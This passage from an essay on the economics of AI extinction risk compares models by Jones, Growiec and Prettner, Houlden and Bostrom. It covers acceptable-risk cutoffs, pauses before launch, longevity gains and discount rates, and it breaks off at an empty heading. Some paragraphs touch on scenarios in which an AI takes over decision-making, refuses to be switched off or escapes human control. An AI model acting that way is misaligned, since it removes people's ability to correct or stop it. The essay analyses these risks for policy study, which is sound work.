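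A short calculation helps explain why infinite wealth cannot justify an 8% risk. When γ is 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. Utility today is therefore 6. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, because 1/*c* would fall to zero. If the alternative were to stay at today's living standards forever, the cutoff would be that gain of 1 divided by the 7 at stake, or about 14%.

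But the alternative includes ordinary growth, which slowly closes the same gap. At 2% growth, the gap, 1/*c*, shrinks by 2% a year, and discounting reduces the weight of each later year by another 2%. The total discounted gap over all future years is half what it would be without ordinary growth, so the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or about 7%.

The result is low because utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. With a γ of 2, the average American is already six-sevenths of the way there. Extinction would take all of that away, while unlimited consumption could add only the last seventh. With a γ of 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption brings infinite utility and justifies any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones calls "unappealing".

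### Why Growiec and Prettner find lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious about a similar gamble. They consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. They argue that growth could explode only if such an AI took over the most important decisions, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. Humanity might then die out immediately because the AI's goals conflicted with human welfare, or later if the AI started with good goals but nobody could correct it when circumstances changed.

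In their preferred case, with a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. With a γ of 2, the cutoff falls to about 0.001%, or one chance in 87,000. With a γ of 1, it rises to 45%, and with a γ of 0.7, society should accept any risk short of certainty.

These cutoffs differ from Jones's mostly because a year of life is valued differently. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at every γ. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level of consumption and let γ determine what a year is worth. Their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption when γ is 1, about 430 years when γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 years when γ is 2. For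 someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million per year of life when γ is 1.5 and $1.9 billion when γ is 2. The US government's figure works out to about $250,000.

If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and nothing else in their model changed, the cutoff would be about 16% at a γ of 1.5 and about 8% at a γ of 2. Their choice of zero point therefore lowers the cutoff more than fiftyfold in the preferred case. Growiec and Prettner present 0.28% as the result of a realistic degree of risk aversion. A γ of 1.5 is realistic, but it is hard to believe that people value a year of life at 430 years of consumption. Someone could defend such a high value by arguing that extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves, but they would have to make that argument separately.

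They also consider AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually. In the preferred case, it would be worth building only if extinction came at least 196 years later. This is equivalent to the 0.28% cutoff, because at a 3% discount rate everything after year 196 carries 0.28% of the total weight.

In some cases, Growiec and Prettner find that society should never build the AI. For example, when they assume a γ of 2 and a fixed 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, no chance of extinction 50 years later is small enough to tolerate, at any of the growth or discount rates they try. But the immediate risk alone is higher than every cutoff they find for a γ of 2. Society would refuse this AI even if it posed no later danger, because the value of life in the model is so high.

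They also find that society should generally refuse AI if its danger keeps growing. They suppose that the yearly chance of extinction rises without limit as AI makes people richer and that AI does nothing to reduce it, so extinction is eventually certain. With a γ of 1.5 or 2, society should refuse AI unless the link between wealth and danger is too weak for their computer to distinguish from zero. If the yearly risk instead has a ceiling below about 0.009%, building AI is acceptable in the preferred case. The version without a ceiling is extreme, but the omission of delayed catastrophe is a real gap in Jones's models, since surviving the arrival of AI would not prove that it was safe.

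### The dispute over γ

In Jones's results, the cutoff drops from 35% to 4.9% as γ rises from 1.01 to 2. Most estimates fall somewhere in between. In his one-time gamble, a γ of 1.5 gives a cutoff of about 10%, roughly Hubinger's estimate of the risk. Someone who agreed with Hubinger would need to know γ to within about a tenth to tell whether 10% growth was worth the risk.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1 because most of the studies they cite estimate it to be that high. Such studies estimate γ from ordinary economic choices, like how much people save when interest rates change. Nobody has estimated γ from choices about extinction, and people may weigh a risk of death differently from a financial risk.

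One way to judge a value of γ is to work out which personal gambles it would justify. Suppose someone who consumes $40,000 a year, and values life as Jones assumes, can play one round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, in return for permanently higher consumption. If γ is 1, the person should play for anything above about $133,000 a year. If γ is 1.5, the threshold rises to $250,000, and if γ is 2, no amount is enough. Many people would refuse to play at $133,000, and probably at $250,000 too, which suggests that γ is well above 1 for deadly gambles, regardless of what their saving behavior implies.

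A good reply in favor of growth, however, is that new products may raise the ceiling on utility itself, a point that Houlden (2024) attributes to the economist Philip Trammell in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*. In 1800 the richest person could not have bought an antibiotic at any price. If AI invents things that no amount of money can buy today, a fixed ceiling understates its benefits, even when γ is high. Jones's infinite-consumption case gives people unlimited amounts of what they already value, so it may poorly describe a century of invention compressed into a shorter period.

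γ also does two jobs in these models. It measures how much people dislike gambles, and it measures how much they dislike having more in some years and less in others. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the two need not go together. A person might be quite happy to save hard for a richer old age and still refuse any bet on human survival. Economists have more general utility functions that separate the two attitudes, but neither paper uses them.

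### Invented risks and missing alternatives

Jones calls his values for δ, 1% and 2% a year, "completely made up". He chose them to illustrate the trade-off, and he developed the one-time gamble partly to avoid choosing a value. The gamble produces a cutoff that readers can compare with their own probability estimates.

Some people would put the yearly risk far higher. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a slowdown using judgements from the AI Futures Project, which puts the risk at 75% for a full-speed takeoff lasting 18 months. Spread evenly, that is about 60% a year. The project has also suggested limiting each leading company to a risk of 1% a month. Under Jones's rule, a society facing that much risk from just one company would need growth above 72% a year to justify running the AI. Jones's δ is therefore modest by the standards of the people most worried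 about AI. As Gan makes clear, though, these figures are judgements too, so they do not show that Jones's δ is wrong.

Lower risk estimates support running the AI. The AI specialists' median of 3% by 2100 averages about 0.04% a year. With 10% growth and a γ of 2, society should then run the AI for about 36 years, at a total risk of 1.4%. This comparison favors AI too much, because the specialists' estimate includes futures in which AI never becomes powerful enough to produce 10% growth, and those futures are probably safer.

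The off-switch model also assumes no economic growth without AI, which makes AI look better than it is. Houlden corrects this by adding 2% growth after the switch-off and spreading the risk over time. With 10% growth under AI, a yearly risk of 1% and a γ of 1.01, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk falls from about 31% to 14%. With a γ of 2, society should never switch the AI on, whereas in Jones's version the AI would run for four and a half years.

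Ordinary growth has this effect for two reasons. If the economy would grow 2% a year without AI, AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth a year instead of 10, and extinction destroys a future that would have become richer anyway. The correction matters much less if AI brings growth of 30%, because 2% is small by comparison. It does not affect the one-time gamble, because Jones already includes 2% growth without AI in that case.

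Neither of Jones's models lets society make AI safer before using it. He accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be reduced further, and says that calculations like his would apply from then on. Houlden adds a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and assumes 30% growth once AI is running. In most of his cases the pause does more harm than good because it delays that growth. It helps only when γ is near 1 and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. At best, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%.

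Houlden then lets society choose the length of the pause. If each year of waiting lowers the risk by about 10%, a five-year pause reduces it from 1% to 0.6% a year, and a 13-year pause reduces it to 0.27%. His original table suggested that pausing was seldom worthwhile. In August 2025, he reported an error in the code, which had picked the best pause among nearby options and missed better ones further away. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the table had shown none, so the original table is not reliable evidence against pausing.

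The size of the benefit from pausing is as much an assumption as Jones's δ. Houlden says a pause would need to come with spending on safety, since waiting alone is unlikely to make AI safer. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Depending on how productive the research is, a large reduction could take a short pause or one lasting years.

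Both of Jones's models also rely on a single planner who chooses for everyone. Jones gives this planner an average person's consumption, though he notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and might accept more risk. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the real decision, and they think such people are unusually willing to run existential risks. They suggest that a γ of 1 or less partly captures what that group would choose. Jones also assumes that the planner can turn AI off, and he leaves aside how a society could do so. On Growiec and Prettner's account, an AI that had taken over would not let anyone turn it off, so a society that planned to run it for four and a half years could face the risk permanently.

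Finally, Jones accepts premise 3 in full. His planner adds up only what happens to individuals, so a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of people. He recognises that many people see a difference and that accounting for it could lower the cutoffs.

Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary reason why people might see extinction as different from separate deaths. Births can make up for separate deaths, so natural selection should produce more fear of a danger that everyone shares than of an equal danger that strikes people independently. That may explain the instinct, but it does not show that the instinct is right. If it were right, and extinction were twice as bad as Jones assumes, every cutoff in the one-time gamble would halve. With 10% growth and a γ of 2, the cutoff would fall from 4.9% to about 2.5%, and the specialists' 3% risk would be too high.

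## Whether longer lives could justify a larger risk

Extra wealth does little for people who already have plenty, but extra years of life may not lose their value so quickly. If AI cured cancer and heart disease, everyone who survived its arrival would gain years of life, which are also what extinction would take away. Jones therefore describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, and adding it to his model sharply raises the cutoffs for acceptable risk.

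### Why extra years justify more risk than extra money

In Jones's one-time gamble, 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He then supposes that AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
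| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, most of the cutoff in the last two columns comes from the lower death rate rather than growth. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year for time preference and another 1% for the chance of dying. At the combined rate of 2%, an endless run of equally good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, today. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5% and raises that value to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. That gain justifies any risk below 1 − 50/67, or about 25%, even if nobody gets richer. Since γ does not enter this calculation, the cutoffs for a γ of 2 and a γ of 3 are close together.

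Much smaller medical gains could make a 10% extinction risk, roughly Hubinger's estimate, acceptable. With 10% growth and a γ of 2, the death rate would have to fall by about 11%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 112.

Caring more about the future can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate for the case where AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2. If the death rate stays the same, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a future that counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. The combined rate is then 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI counts eleven times as much as the future without it.

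The 91% figure is fragile because it depends on a combined rate just above zero, where the value of the future is close to infinite. Jones also keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In his simpler example without this endless growth, the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future, so doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50% to double lifespans.

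### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Jones treats longer life as one benefit among several, but Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* bases most of its argument on it. Some critics liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk of death. Bostrom thinks this comparison ignores the people who will die without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within several decades unless medicine changes radically. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

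He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small chance each day of a fatal attack. Surgery carries a much higher chance of death that day, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether to operate depends on how long the patient would otherwise live, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a better surgeon will be available soon.

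Bostrom keeps to his person-affecting view and assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, so people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). He also assumes that failure would kill everyone at once.

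If the probability of failure is *p*, launching superintelligence now gives people (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching it gives them 40. Launching increases life expectancy when

*p* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, perhaps because aging proved too hard to cure, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, this cutoff would rise to 66.7% and the earlier one to 98.6%.

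Someone can accept the level of risk that most experts estimate without believing in 1,400-year lives. A 10% risk breaks even once life expectancy after a successful launch reaches 44.4 years, a gain of less than four and a half years. A gain that small is much easier to defend, which makes the argument harder to dismiss than the 97% figure might suggest.

But these cutoffs compare launching now with never launching, so they don't show that launching now is better than waiting for a safer system. A patient's choice is usually closer to that second comparison. On his website, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the version he posted on the online forum LessWrong, he calls this "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

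### When to launch

In Bostrom's timing models, society can delay launching AI while researchers make it safer. In the simplest model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before launch, and research reduces the remaining risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage a year.

Suppose the risk is 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year. After one year the risk is 45%, so the chance of success is 55%. About 2.5% of people die in the meantime, which leaves each person with a 53.6% chance of reaching the better future, so waiting is worthwhile. If research cut the risk by only 1% a year, that chance would be 49.2%, and it would be better to launch at once.

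Bostrom's formula can be rearranged to give the level of risk at which waiting should stop:

*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the death rate before launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the death rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress. When research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 10.5%, and society should wait until the risk has fallen to 19% and then launch, however high the risk was to begin with. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, society should launch at 69%, because further delay achieves so little. If research cuts it by 50% a year, society should wait until the risk reaches 3.4%, which does not take long.

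Bostrom then changes how people value future years. The table gives his best launch dates when research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | At once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | At once | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
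| As above, but extra years have diminishing value | At once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A 3% discount rate delays the launch by at most two or three years here, but it greatly lowers the 97% cutoff for launching now rather than never. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the cutoff falls to 44%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the cutoff falls from 33% to 15%. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for a much better life.

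Bostrom allows for each extra year of life being worth less than the last, because few people would flip a coin between dying now and doubling their remaining years. He uses a γ of 0.26, taken from research in health economics. It isn't comparable to Jones's γ, which applies to consumption rather than years of life. Ignoring discounting, someone with 40 years left and a γ of 0.26 would flip a coin between dying now and living another 102 years. Many people would surely refuse that bet too, so 0.26 may be too low for gambles this large.

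The model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year is a bigger problem. At that rate, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die each year, but the actual number is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Most people alive today are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon, so about a third as many people would die during a short delay as the model implies. With the actual death rate and safety progress of 10% a year, a short wait is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 6%, rather than 19%. The correction matters less for long delays, because today's population would grow old in the meantime.

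### Fast development and a short pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their research. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 3.6 months cut the risk by 30%, which would take seven years at a rate of 5% a year.

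Because of this burst, many of his settings favour a short pause just before deployment. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is a little over nine months, and the risk at launch is about 9%. If it starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 20%.

Bostrom also considers a case where society can shorten the time before superintelligence exists. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 20%, it should then build the system immediately, study it for 1.3 years and launch, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 10%, roughly one percentage point higher than without the speed-up, but launch would come four and a half years sooner.

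This strategy depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has measured. In the model, all the danger also comes at launch, but a system capable of killing everyone might cause harm while researchers were still studying it. Bostrom recognises that the launch may be gradual and thinks the same trade-offs would apply, but a gradual launch would make it harder to know when to pause.

Competition could also prevent the pauses Bostrom recommends. He says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, but many of those pauses last more than a year. If companies rushed to build superintelligence and then could not pause, they would have given up the slower years of safety research without getting the faster progress that the pause was supposed to allow.

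Safety tests could help society decide how long the pause should last. Bostrom models tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, though they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, when society does not know the initial risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

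### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later, when it mattered. If people ignored warnings and no disaster followed, they might stop listening to those who had given them. Badly designed rules could add paperwork without making AI safer.

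Development might also continue in secret, in less cooperative countries, or in military programmes exempt from the pause. Governments might compete harder once the campaign for a pause had shown them how important AI was, or accuse one another of cheating on an agreement. Enforcing a pause might require a system of control that pushed the world towards totalitarianism.

The list also includes the risk that a pause could cause a recession and leave people fighting over limited resources. Some campaigners might turn violent, while AI companies might unite defensively and sideline safety researchers. Existing AI systems would remain dangerous for longer, without help from more advanced ones. The pause might never end. If it did, AI could advance suddenly because chips and algorithms had kept improving in the meantime.

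The likelihood of these harms depends on who pauses. Bostrom sees advantages in a leading company using its lead to pause, because this needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, and a strictly enforced global ban would be the most likely to become permanent. He thinks the United States and China might reach a limited agreement to suspend large training runs for a fixed time.

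Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible", but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. They are a good reason to design a pause carefully. Without probabilities, they don't show that pausing would be worse than continuing, which has its own dangers. Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### Whether superintelligence would bring longer lives, and whether anything else could

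No one knows whether a superintelligence could stop people from aging. Even if it could, new treatments would take time to arrive. In Bostrom's model, the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence succeeds. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Some of these delays would presumably also apply to treatments developed by a superintelligence.

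A delay alone would barely affect the cutoff. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, it would fall from 97.1% to 96.4%, because survivors would still gain centuries of life. Doubt about whether the treatments would ever work matters more, although the cutoff remains surprisingly high even when success is unlikely. Suppose a successful superintelligence had only a 1% chance of extending life expectancy to 1,400 years and otherwise left it at 40. The average would be 53.6 years, enough in the model to justify a 25% risk of extinction. Few people would accept that risk for a 1% chance of very long lives. With a 3% discount rate, the cutoff in this case would be 0.8%, so the 25% figure depends almost entirely on valuing a year of life many centuries away as much as next year.

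Longer lives might also come without superintelligence, through ordinary medical research or specialised AI. This would weaken the comparison with surgery, because the patient would have a safer treatment. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

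He also models a world in which the death rate falls to 0.07% a year before deployment. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If the starting risk is 80% and the discount rate is 1.5%, the best pause reaches 22 years.

LessWrong readers objected that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although it could change his conclusions considerably. Some also asked why he had left out cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. He replied that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but noted that longevity research had advanced slowly and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. Both points are fair, but neither is an estimate of how likely progress is. Even a modest chance of a safer route to longer life strengthens the case for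 waiting, and society could raise that chance by paying for the research.

Death may not be the worst outcome either. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary on the same forum, criticises the paper for ignoring futures worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by one's political enemies. Other readers suggested that whoever controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in servitude. If such outcomes are possible, people who took the gamble would be risking more than their remaining 40 years, and the cutoff would be lower.

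On the other hand, an AI that escaped human control might not kill everyone. Bostrom says that under his assumptions the acceptable chance of an AI with the wrong goals could therefore be higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. He reaches this result because he counts only the length and quality of people's lives. If humanity permanently lost control of its future but people lived comfortably for centuries, that would count as a success in his calculation, though many people would call it an existential catastrophe.

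### Whether people would take the gamble

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these odds. He predicts that most, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and the answers would probably depend on how the question was worded. Still, the coin flip shows that people don't simply maximise their expected years of life, and it is paternalistic to assume that they would if they thought about it properly.

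Bostrom thinks any feeling that 70 or so years of life are enough comes largely from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age today, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive even in poor health, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

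The surgery comparison is weakest when it comes to the effect on other people, because a patient's children and country live on if the patient dies in an operation. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives. Grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive, so it leaves out the wish to have grandchildren one day and the wish that humanity should continue.

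A person-affecting view can include these wishes. If people alive today want humanity to survive, extinction frustrates something they care about, even if the unborn don't count for their own sake. Bostrom's calculation excludes such wishes because it measures only years of life and their quality. LessWrong readers argued that this choice largely determines his answer. He replied that he was exploring one moral view that might form part of a better one, and that he would not endorse it as the whole truth. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. That is true, but a government can favour its present citizens and still regard extinction as much worse than their deaths.

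A small amount of concern for humanity's survival makes a large difference in his own model. In the version without discounting, with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best launch date is 9.4 years away, at a risk of 19%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity safer, they could wait 19.6 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

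Another objection on LessWrong started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. But it would leave 240 million people alive, so anyone who cares about humanity's survival should think the first option is even worse.

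He answered that 97% is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. He also suggested that there may be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing technology to advance, and that a lottery would produce very unequal outcomes. The first reply is correct, but the objection still applies to his more elaborate models. If society launches at a 20% risk, the equivalent lottery kills 1.6 billion people. In the second reply, he accepts that the decision involves more than life expectancy, which was the critics' point.

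Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for speed while leaving himself room to say, when challenged, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. (He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent.) Philosophers often explore views they don't hold, and Bostrom states his restriction openly. But he also writes, without that restriction, that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette". A reader who skips the qualifications could easily take the surgery comparison as his verdict on the whole question.

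In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers civilisation faces while it waits, and was surprised to find that launching at a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. In the model, people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Binder therefore warned that spreading safety techniques might not always make humanity safer, because selfish developers might be willing to launch at a risk that humanity as a whole should refuse.

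## Discount rates and the value of future generations

Humanity as a whole, in Binder's sense, includes people who are not yet born. A discount rate gives those people less weight the later they live, and a person-affecting view ignores anyone whose existence depends on the decision. Both count extinction as a smaller loss, which seems to make a gamble on AI easier to justify. But discounting can also make the gamble harder to justify, because it reduces the weight of AI's benefits, many of which lie in the future.

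### The two parts of a discount rate

Economists usually build a society's discount rate from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying theory in 1928:

*d* = ρ + γ*g*

Here *d* is the discount rate for money, ρ (rho) is pure time preference (discounting for time alone), *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and γ is risk aversion, as before. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 3%.

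The other part, γ*g*, accounts for people in a growing economy becoming richer, so that an extra dollar does less for them. Someone who thinks a child born in 2126 matters just as much as a child born today can still discount future money if they expect the later child to be better off.

Small differences in the discount rate have a large effect over a century. The last column of the table discounts deaths at the same rate, which is much more controversial than discounting money.

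| Discount rate | Value today of $100 in 100 years | When eight billion deaths would count for less than one death today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $37 | After about 2,290 years |
| 3% | $5.20 | After about 770 years |
| 7% | $0.12 | After about 340 years |

A well-known dispute about climate change depended on these numbers. In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a ρ of 0.1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which give a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who favoured a slower start to cutting emissions, used roughly 1.5%, 2 and 2% for the same parameters, which give 5.5%. $100 a century from now is worth about $25 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's. About two-thirds of the gap between their rates comes from γ*g* rather than impatience.

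The growth part of the discount rate applies to dollars but not to lives. Suppose AI raised growth to 10% a year for 50 years, and people then consumed about 148 times as much as we do now. With a γ of 2, an extra dollar would be worth about 1/22,000 as much to them as to us. But under Jones's utility function, a year of their lives would be worth slightly more than a year of ours, because they would live better. Whether to discount future deaths at all therefore depends on ρ.

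### Whether a later life should count for less

Ramsey thought ρ should be zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. According to Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, moral philosophers broadly agree with Ramsey.

The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to imagine learning, on their twenty-first birthday, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At a discount rate of 1%, a death today would have counted for less than one 700-millionth as much as a death in her time, so even a small treat for her might have outweighed it. Hardly anyone believes that, but the same rate would give a death in the year 4000 similarly little weight today.

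Parfit had already criticized the practice in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981). He argued that most reasons for discounting are about something other than time. In *Energy policy and the further future* (1983), he considered three such reasons: distant effects are less certain, money can earn a return in the meantime, and later people may be richer. He accepted that these can matter but thought analysts should account for each one directly. If a harm is unlikely, for example, they should multiply it by its probability, whether it would happen next year or in 200 years.

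The argument about returns works for money. An investment of $5.20 at 3% grows to about $100 in a century, so it would be wasteful to spend $50 today on a project that pays $100 then. The argument fails for losses that money cannot compensate for, such as ruined health. It fails completely for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the investment.

The one good reason to discount future lives slightly is that humanity might die out from some other cause first. A benefit in 2126 should therefore be multiplied by the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it. The Stern Review used a pure time discount rate of 0.1% a year to account for this possibility, not for impatience.

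The main argument for a higher ρ is that people are impatient. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes two dominant ways of setting a public discount rate, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. Supporters of the market approach say that a democratic government should respect the preferences its citizens reveal when they borrow and save. They argue that it would be odd for economists to overrule millions of people on the basis of a philosophical theory.

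But people who borrow for a holiday are giving up their own future income, so their choice is little guide to how much harm they may justifiably do to others. Ramsey may have drawn this distinction. Before the 1928 paper, he had told the Apostles, a private society at Cambridge, that the eventual death of the world counted for almost nothing at compound discount. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests that Ramsey was using his personal rate in the talk and a rate for public policy in the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) calls this explanation "entirely convincing".

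People's impatience also varies too much to yield a single discount rate. Bostrom gives the example of someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. An ordinary discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the hesitation. He worries that leaders might similarly put off launching superintelligence each time the date arrived.

Another argument for a positive ρ is that without one, people alive now would be morally required to give up too much. In the simplest growth model, where savings earn a constant return *i*, the best share of income to save is (*i* − ρ)/(γ*i*). With a return of 5% and a γ of 1.5, people should save about a quarter of their income if ρ is 3% and two-thirds if ρ is zero. Saving two-thirds would be a very heavy burden, particularly as the beneficiaries would be richer than the people who made the sacrifice. This is a strong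 objection to asking each generation to do whatever is best for all the others, but it can be met by limiting how much any generation must give up, without treating later people as less important. Such a limit would not entitle people to put their successors' existence at risk.

Mogensen thinks philosophers may have overlooked a better argument for discounting: people can have special reasons to care about those close to them. Parents may favour their own children, and perhaps a generation may favour its near descendants. Parfit objected that this gives no reason to discount grave harms. A father may buy presents for his own daughter and not a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's daughter to benefit his own. Mogensen defends the argument against Parfit, but it's least convincing when the harm is as grave as extinction.

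Pure time preference is a poor reason to give future lives much less weight in a decision about AI. Most governments' cost-benefit calculations use a much higher discount rate than ethics alone would support for lives, partly because those calculations were designed for money.

### The rates that governments use

US regulators currently use discount rates of 3% and 7%, both from Circular A-4, the 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the 3% rate is for effects on consumption and the 7% rate is for effects on investment. The 2003 guidance also lets agencies test a lower rate when a regulation has important effects on later generations.

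The main rate was lower for just over a year. OMB proposed 1.7% in April 2023 and settled on 2% that November, according to Xie's *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. At 2%, a benefit of $100 a century away is worth almost $14 today. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version of the circular in an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025). In March, OMB (2026) issued new discount rates under a different circular, but those apply to decisions such as whether the government should lease or buy, not to regulatory analysis.

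According to the University of York (2026), Britain's Treasury cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in November 2026 after an academic review, and promised to reassess it every five years. At the new rate, a £100 benefit 30 years from now has a present value of about £41, up from about £36.

None of these governments chose its rate with human extinction in mind. An official who discounted deaths at 7% a year would have to conclude that killing eight billion people in the 2360s or later was less serious than killing one person now.

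### Whether a high discount rate favours taking the risk

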